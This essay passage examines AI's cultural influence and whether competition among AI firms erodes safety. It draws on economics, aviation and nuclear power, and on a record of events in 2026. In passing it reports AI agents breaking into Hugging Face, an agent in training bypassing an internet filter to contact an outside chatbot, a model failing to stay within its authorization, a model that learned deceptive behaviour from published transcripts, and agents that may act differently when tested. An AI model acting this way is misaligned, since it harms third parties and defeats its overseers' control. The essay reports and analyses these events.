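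Experiments have found that AI can persuade people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), tested 19 language models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and prompting the models to persuade made them much more persuasive, but the methods that worked also tended to make their claims less accurate. This counts against a strong reading of Mercier. Persuasive AI can evidently spread good information too. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, for at least two months.

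Neither experiment measured c, the number of other people each convert persuades. The researchers chose the message and paid people to take part, so the results provide little evidence about whether an opinion could keep spreading after the experiment ended. An experiment could test this by asking each participant to discuss the subject with a friend and then surveying the friend.

### Changes in language

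AI's influence on language is easier to observe outside the laboratory, but it is harder to show that AI caused the change. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube, and later a large collection of podcasts. They found that speakers used words that ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write, though this is less likely in unscripted podcasts. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish language change caused by machines from ordinary language change.

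A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, even when they described Indian customs. The experiment shows an effect during the task, but not a lasting change in how participants write or think.

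People also resist AI's influence on their language. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta reported in 2025 that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after commentators identified it as a sign of AI writing, while less conspicuous words that AI favors, such as "significant", kept rising. People removed what they could recognize, as farmers did with the weeds in rice fields. If this is typical, AI's longest-lasting influence on language may be the part that readers don't notice.

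### Personas that users pass on

Anecdotes come closer than experiments to what Kulveit fears. In 2024 Google's AI search feature suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, apparently because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Kulveit recounts that a journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and that AI systems then cited the article in support of the recipe. The idea passed back and forth between people and AI systems, but there is no sign that cooks adopted it.

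Kulveit and colleagues also mention Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023 after it declared its love for a journalist. Users posted its conversations online, where developers of later models could collect them as training data. In a similar but better documented case, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had picked up behavior from published transcripts of an experiment on deceptive AI. Anthropic found the cause and trained the model further to correct it. This is evidence that a persona can pass to a new model through published text and that a developer can interrupt the process.

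In "The Rise of Parasitic AI" (2025), Adele Lopez documented "spiralism" by collecting posts from users whose chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had adopted mystical personas preoccupied with spirals and awakening. Some users shared prompts meant to produce the same persona in other people's chatbots, or posted texts in the hope that future models would train on them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users attached to it protested, not all of them spiralists, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. A commenter on Kulveit's essay describes the spiralists as willing carriers who help a model at their own expense.

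That goes beyond the evidence. Lopez searched for striking cases, so her collection can't show how common they are, whether the personas harmed most of the users, or whether the shared prompts worked better than any other mystical text. The resemblance between personas doesn't prove copying either, since chatbots may rebuild similar personas from shared training, as cultural attraction would predict. Anthropic found in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they usually drifted toward consciousness and spiritual themes, with no user spreading a prompt.

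Researchers could separate these explanations by giving fresh chatbots either the shared prompts or equally long mystical texts from elsewhere, then comparing the resulting personas. They would also have to follow a random sample of users to learn how many passed a persona on and whether those users were worse off. For now the personas also depend on a company keeping the model running, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users who had saved their prompts could try them on another model, but they could not keep GPT-4o's weights.

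## How firms evolve and whether competition wears away safety

Companies make most of the decisions about which AI models people use. OpenAI, for example, decided when GPT-4o would stop running. In line 6 of his argument, Hendrycks claims that competition pushes companies to decide badly, because those that spend time and money on safety lose ground to those that don't. Economists have argued since 1950 about whether markets select among firms in this way, and they have also measured how strong the selection is.

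### Survival without foresight

In 1950, most economic theory assumed that firms choose whatever brings the highest profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain. Suppose one product will probably earn a modest sum, while another may earn a fortune or ruin the firm. A manager told to maximize profits still wouldn't know which one to make.

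Alchian therefore asked what happens to firms, not what their managers intend. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning got them there. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not make the highest possible profit, just as a slow runner can win a race against slower ones.

Armen Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. Anyone who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic the next day, although no driver planned ahead. Economists can similarly predict the effect of higher wages. Even if no employer responds by cutting staff, firms that happen to need fewer workers will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labor.

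Alchian also argued that luck plays a large part in which firms survive. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, the heirs of about a dozen pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started out.

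In this theory, imitation takes the place of heredity. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and they sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. Alchian thus supports Hendrycks on one point, that safety could decline across an industry without any executive wanting it to. But he gives no reason to expect a careful company to fail as long as it covers its costs, even if a careless rival earns more.

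Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, went further while defending standard theory against the charge that it was unrealistic. He argued that firms behave as if they maximized profits, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had calculated the angles, though he hasn't. A firm that doesn't behave this way, in his view, will lose resources and can keep going only if somebody supplies more from outside.

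According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary and mainstream economists both claim Alchian's article as support. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) read it much as Friedman would, as showing that economists can make useful predictions about firms that can't maximize profits. But for Alchian, surviving firms are only better than their actual competitors, while for Friedman they come close to the best possible, which requires somebody to have tried the best option. If no AI company has tried a cheap and effective safety method, competition can't spread it.

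### What selection needs in order to work

The economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's approach in "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (1952). Animals compete because they have more young than the food supply can support. Firms don't breed, so competition among them depends on people who start and expand businesses to make money, and a theory that leaves out motives leaves out the source of the competition. Penrose also pointed out that firms can change their environment. An AI company that persuades a government to require safety tests changes what its rivals must do to survive.

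Sidney Winter raised a different problem in 1964, which is that markets can reward a way of doing business only if firms keep doing it. A firm that makes one good decision by luck will have more money next year, but its growth won't spread good decisions unless it keeps making them and reinvests its profits. A firm that would do best in a settled market may also fail before the market settles. For example, an AI company whose careful testing could win it most of the hospital business in 2030 might run out of money in 2027.

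Winter and Richard Nelson addressed the problem of persistence with their theory of routines. Routines last because employees know their own parts in them, often without written instructions, and because changing a routine can reopen old quarrels between departments. In one of their simulations, a firm looked for new techniques, by experimenting or copying other firms, only if its return on capital fell below 16%.

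A month of safety testing before each release is also a routine. On this theory, a prosperous company will probably keep it, while a struggling one may consider cutting it to a week. Competition would then wear away safety mainly at companies in trouble, which is a narrower prediction than Hendrycks makes.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that most organizations can change much. They argued in 1977 and 1984 that customers and lenders favor organizations that perform reliably, and that whatever makes an organization reliable also makes it rigid. They concluded that industries change mainly because new organizations replace old ones that fail. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett found some support for this in 1993, when they reported that Finnish newspapers were more likely to fail after changing their content or how often they appeared.

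Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that careful AI companies will stay careful and shrink, whereas Nelson and Winter's implies that they will become less careful under pressure and may not shrink at all. So far AI companies look more like the firms Nelson and Winter describe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each rewritten their main safety policies since 2023, and none of them has failed.

### The market-share equation

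Evolutionary economists express this kind of selection as an equation for market share. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, write it as

Δsᵢ = f(πᵢ − Π̄)sᵢ

Here sᵢ is firm i's market share in the previous period, Δsᵢ is the change in that share, πᵢ is the firm's productivity and Π̄ is the industry's average productivity. The function f rises with the gap between πᵢ and Π̄, so a firm gains share when it is more productive than average and loses share when it is less productive. Biologists use the same kind of equation, called a replicator equation, for the shares of competing types in a population.

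Suppose two firms each have half of a market, and the careful one grows 5% less each period. That is, it reaches only 95% of the size it would have reached by growing as fast as its rival. After n periods its share is

0.95ⁿ / (1 + 0.95ⁿ)

This gives the careful firm a market share of about 37% after 10 periods and 7% after 50. With a small handicap, the firm eventually loses most of its share, provided that nothing else changes for 50 periods. The table shows results under other assumptions.

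| What happens | Careful firm's share after 10 periods | Share after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 37% | 7% |
| The handicap shrinks by a tenth each period | 42% | 38% |
| After period 10, a regulator makes the rival equally careful | 37% | 37% |
| After period 10, the careful firm copies its careless rival | 37% | 37% |
| An accident halves the careless firm once every ten periods | 54% | 71% |

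The cost of care may well fall, since a company that has built a good automatic test can reuse it on the next model. The accident could be a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of frightened customers, so this row covers liability as well as bad luck.

The regulator and the copying firm lead to exactly the same market shares, although both firms are careful in the first case and neither is in the second. Market shares alone therefore don't show whether safety has improved or collapsed. Imitation can wear away safety much faster than the replicator equation suggests, because a careful firm can decide to drop its precautions in a single meeting.

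The example also assumes that customers don't care about safety, that luck plays no part, and that growth depends only on how each firm runs its business. Even if all this holds, a firm can lose market share without failing. If the careless firm grows by 20% per period, the careful one grows by 14%. After 50 periods the careful firm is about 700 times its original size, so it easily survives by Alchian's standard.

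However, it has less influence over the industry, which is the subject of line 7. The outcome depends heavily on whether the handicap is really 5%. It could be larger for a company that delays a major release by months, or negative if safer systems are easier to sell. Without an estimate of the handicap, we can use the equation to explain how competition could drive out careful companies, but we can't predict whether that will happen.

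### How strongly markets sort firms

Economists have measured selection most carefully in manufacturing, with productivity as the trait. An industry's productivity can rise because individual plants improve, because plants that were already productive expand, or because better new plants replace worse ones that close. *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, separates these effects for American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. Productivity, measured relative to the labor, equipment, buildings and materials used, rose by about 10% over the decade. The table shows two ways of dividing up that rise.

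| Source of the rise | Using plants' shares at the start | Using their average shares |
|---|---|---|
| Change inside continuing plants | 48% | 65% |
| Shifts of share between continuing plants | −8% | 10% |
| Plants that improved and also gained share | 34% | Split between the rows above |
| New plants replacing closed ones | 26% | 25% |

This division closely resembles the Price equation, with change inside plants corresponding to transmission and shifts in share corresponding to selection. The third row raises the difficulty that Okasha and Godfrey-Smith disagreed about, because an improvement that comes with growth belongs equally to transmission and selection.

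Foster and colleagues explain that part of the difference between the columns may come from faulty data. If a plant overstates its output in one year, it will seem to have become larger and more productive, which inflates the third row. Averaging the two years reduces this problem. By both methods, change inside plants was the largest source of growth, and openings and closures contributed about a quarter. Their contribution increases over longer periods, so studies that cover only a few years may underestimate selection.

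Dosi and colleagues studied about 36,000 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007. In the typical industry, shifts of share between existing firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The negative figure means workers moved, on balance, toward less productive firms. The American and British markets don't appear to have been harsher than the French, although one might have expected them to be. The researchers could not measure the effect of firms opening and closing with their data.

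Dosi and colleagues then tested whether more productive firms grow faster. In the typical industry, productivity accounted for 14% to 19% of the variation in sales growth. Nearly all of this came from recent changes in productivity, not from its level, so a firm that had just improved tended to grow but one that had long been efficient did not. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), an earlier paper by Giulio Bottazzi, Dosi, Secchi and others, found an even weaker link in France and Italy.

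Dosi and colleagues suggest that firms in one industry often don't compete with one another. A buyer choosing a Fiat 500 is not considering a Ferrari, so comparing the productivity of the two makers is little help in predicting which will grow. The AI market may divide the same way. A bank that needs a reliable system for checking loans and a teenager who wants an entertaining companion aren't choosing between the same products, and a careful company could do well with banks while losing the teenagers.

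These results make the 50-period forecast doubtful. If markets reward productivity this weakly, they may also be slow to punish modest spending on safety. But they may be just as slow to reward a company for being safe, so weak selection doesn't support Boudry and Friederich's argument much more than it supports Hendrycks's.

Competition can still matter when selection is weak, because some of the change inside plants presumably happened because managers feared losing customers. If AI companies resemble manufacturers, most changes in the industry's safety will come from managers adding or dropping precautions within their companies, and only a small part from careful companies shrinking.

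### Few companies, outside money and quick imitation

One difference between AI companies and these manufacturers is that only a handful of AI companies build the most capable models. Luck has more influence when there are so few firms. Dosi and colleagues report that annual sales growth within an industry had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in France and 40 in Britain. If luck made the growth of the two firms in the example vary this much, independently each year, the careful firm would still have about a 28% chance of being the larger one after ten years using the French figure, and 39% using the British one.

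This is only a rough guide, since part of that variation reflects lasting differences between firms. An economist could predict fairly accurately how many careful firms would be ahead in a thousand such pairs, but the result for a single pair might depend on who hired a particular engineer or whose data center opened on time. One careful company's success or failure therefore won't prove that care helps or hurts firms in competition.

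Evolutionary biologists call the corresponding effect drift. A harmful gene can become universal in a population of ten animals by chance, though it would almost certainly disappear from a population of a million. Similarly, poor safety practices that spread by luck, as baby names do, are more likely to take over when there are only a few companies.

Friedman's exception for firms that receive outside money also applies to much of the AI industry. CNBC reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. In Alchian's account, the market would have removed such a firm, but investors kept OpenAI growing because they expected large profits later. A firm's survival can therefore depend more on investors' beliefs about the future than on what customers pay now.

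Investors could help or harm safety. Those who fear a disastrous lawsuit may insist on precautions, and patient ones can fund work that earns nothing this year. But if investors believe that one company will eventually dominate, they have reason to reward whichever is ahead, and a three-month delay looks much worse. Google and Meta can fund AI research with advertising revenue, so they could pay for precautions for years if they chose to. Dosi and colleagues found that selection was generally stronger among smaller firms, which have fewer resources to fall back on.

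Companies also copy one another quickly, so a careless company can profit from a shortcut only until its rivals take it too. This copying weakens selection among companies.

### Companies, models and practices

Selection among companies, among models and among practices can go in different directions. A company grows by gaining customers, money and staff. A model spreads when people run more copies of it or build new models from it. A practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, spreads when more companies adopt it.

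A company can prosper while dropping its own models, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o, and a practice can disappear even if every company that used it survives. Hendrycks describes selection among companies when he writes that less scrupulous developers will outcompete careful ones. His claim that companies will copy the agent that avoids getting caught is about selection among practices, which can happen without any company failing.

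Written safety policies are an example of how practices can spread between firms. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This burdensome precaution spread among direct competitors in eight months, which a simple theory that competition erodes safety would not predict.

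In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety policy allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on its competitors. The practice of writing a safety policy had spread among firms first, and the practice of making it conditional on rivals spread later. Market-share figures could not have shown either change.

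Subsidies that help careful companies survive competition would achieve little if those companies copied their less careful rivals anyway. Rules that require a particular practice work better in that case, because they remove the advantage of dropping it.

### Hendrycks's evidence that safety has declined

Hendrycks supports line 6 with the history of AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching 200 million moves per second under explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced two decades later, taught itself by playing millions of games, and the reasons for its moves were much harder to understand. Large language models then learned abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks says developers used to talk about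 designing AI systems and now talk about steering them, and he attributes this loss of control to competition.

The history doesn't show that competition caused the loss of transparency. Researchers adopted deep learning because it could do things that hand-written rules could not, such as recognize a face or translate a novel. A single company with no rivals would have had the same reason to switch. Isolating the effect of competition would require comparing developers who used similar methods under different amounts of competitive pressure.

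Opacity is also only one aspect of safety. AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue, but neither can hurt anyone. Safety has improved on some other measures since 2023. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same for a model released six months later. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. More capable models can do more damage when their safeguards fail, so risk may not fall even if safeguards improve.

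Hendrycks's better point is that safety has to keep up with performance. He accepts that companies have some economic reasons to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. If each new model is twice as dangerous as the last without safeguards, but its safeguards are only 50% better, competition makes the world riskier even though every company's safeguards have improved. Testing this would require measuring both safety and performance, and companies have much clearer measures of performance than of safety.

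### What aviation and nuclear power show

Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. They attribute the improvement in aviation safety to better physics and engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers' demand for safe flights. They cite Pan Am as an example of a company penalized for poor safety. After a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, investigations revealed serious security failures, and the cost of legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

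American airlines provide a test, because the government stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978. Competition became much fiercer, and fatal accidents per flight continued to decline. But the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Her finding fits Nelson and Winter's prediction that firms in trouble are the ones that cut corners. It also suggests that an industry can become safer on average while competition makes some firms more dangerous.

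The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case for Boudry and Friederich. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, so it decided to put new engines on an old design instead of building a new plane. It added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and it resisted extra training for pilots, which would have made the plane more expensive for airlines. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

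Regulators then grounded the plane worldwide, and Boeing lost billions of dollars but stayed in business. Airlines that wanted a large new jet had only one other major supplier, with a waiting list of several years. When an industry has two or three firms, customers may be unable to punish even a terrible failure by leaving. The most capable AI models also come from very few companies, although switching chatbots is much easier than replacing a fleet of aircraft.

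Boudry and Friederich use nuclear power as an example of an industry that became safer despite fears that rival providers would build cheap reactors and let standards slip. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting its accidents, and engineers' estimates of the risk of core damage have fallen. But the example shows little about the effects of competition, because the industry had so little of it. For decades, most American reactors belonged to utilities with local monopolies, which could pass the cost of safety on to customers, and a state-controlled company ran nearly all of France's reactors.

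A later change provides better evidence. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. In 2014, the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest and found no sign that their safety had worsened, and some signs that it had improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for a fault, so the owners lost money from the same events that worried inspectors.

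Nuclear companies also have an unusual interest in one another's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded an institute to inspect each other's plants, because they expected another accident at any plant to threaten them all. AI companies may have a similar interest, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them. But without inspections, this interest gives each company a stronger reason to want its rivals to be careful than to be careful itself.

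Boudry and Friederich discuss two important differences between AI and these industries. Engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand AI models, and AI has many more uses. A regulator can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, but no comparable list exists for a system that writes software, gives medical advice and negotiates contracts. Boudry and Friederich reply that so many uses will bring many kinds of testers and rules, each selecting for something people want. That is plausible for common uses, where thousands of customers will notice a fault, but less plausible for a rare misuse that no customer is looking for.

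Hendrycks also points out that radiation isn't trying to escape, as an AI agent might be. An agent may behave differently when it can detect a test, whereas a reactor behaves the same whether or not inspectors are present.

Whether market competition rewards safety depends mostly on who gets hurt. Plane crashes hurt passengers, so airlines lose customers if people think they are unsafe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company. A customer who wanted the most capable agent had little reason to leave OpenAI, and might even have taken the attack as proof of the agent's skill. Consumer demand can't protect outsiders in such cases, so the pressure for safety has to come from courts, regulators or the company's own staff.

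### The record of 2026

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest recent evidence for line 6. The 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Instead, it promised regular public reports on risk and plans for reducing it.

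Even Anthropic, whose founders were safety-minded, gave up its unconditional promise without losing the market to anyone. Nelson and Winter's model doesn't fit perfectly either, because Anthropic was growing fast, not struggling and searching for a better routine. Its managers were considering the disadvantages of pausing if rivals carried on, so the change was guided variation under competitive pressure.

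Competition led Anthropic to drop a commitment to accept a large loss in the future, but the revision doesn't show that its models became more dangerous. A promise to pause has no effect until the conditions for pausing are met, and public reports may improve safety in the meantime.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is evidence against the view that competition wears away safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its own account, "Path to Astra" (September 2026). No law required these pauses, and they delayed OpenAI in a race where weeks are thought to matter.

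They were also short. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, two days after classifying it as the company's first model to reach "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Hendrycks could say that competition got the model released anyway, and Boudry and Friederich could say that the developers had bred a tamer version for the public. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one fits better depends on whether the restrictions hold.

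OpenAI went further in a second round of pauses. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026). Later that month Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

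In this case OpenAI selected against one of its own models because of a safety problem, as the domestication argument predicts. It did so despite competition from Anthropic, which had launched a new model on September 22. Investors did not obviously punish OpenAI for this. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That is weak evidence, because such talks start long before they become public and investors may have expected only a brief delay.

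Competition may weaken precautions against accidents that haven't happened yet more than it weakens fixes made after an accident. Anthropic weakened a promise about future dangers in February, before the year's worst incidents. OpenAI stopped work after its agents had broken into another company's computers, and again after an agent had evaded its controls. Many aviation rules also followed crashes. If competition does have this effect, aviation's history is reassuring about failures that people can survive and learn from, but much less so about a first failure that is catastrophic.

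Some safety practices also spread between rivals. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. So one company's public commitment was enough to get its closest competitor to at least promise the same. Amodei's other proposals, for coordination across the industry and between countries, need many more participants, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary.

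On September 29 six large technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development"). An auditor could help customers, who can't see for themselves what they are buying. But the accord is voluntary, so a company under pressure could abandon it as easily as Anthropic changed its own policy.

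Laws are harder for firms to abandon than voluntary commitments. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. In the market-share example, a rule like this would make the careless firm bear some of the same costs as the careful one. The law's effect depends on whether New York can check that companies follow the protocols they publish.

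Governments compete too, and this can weaken the rules they set. The European Union postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay as part of a program to make European business more competitive. Hendrycks's argument covers states as well as companies, and this delay is a better example of it than the history of chess programs.

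By early October OpenAI had said it would resume the paused training only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Its managers will find that commitment harder to keep if a competitor releases a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra first.
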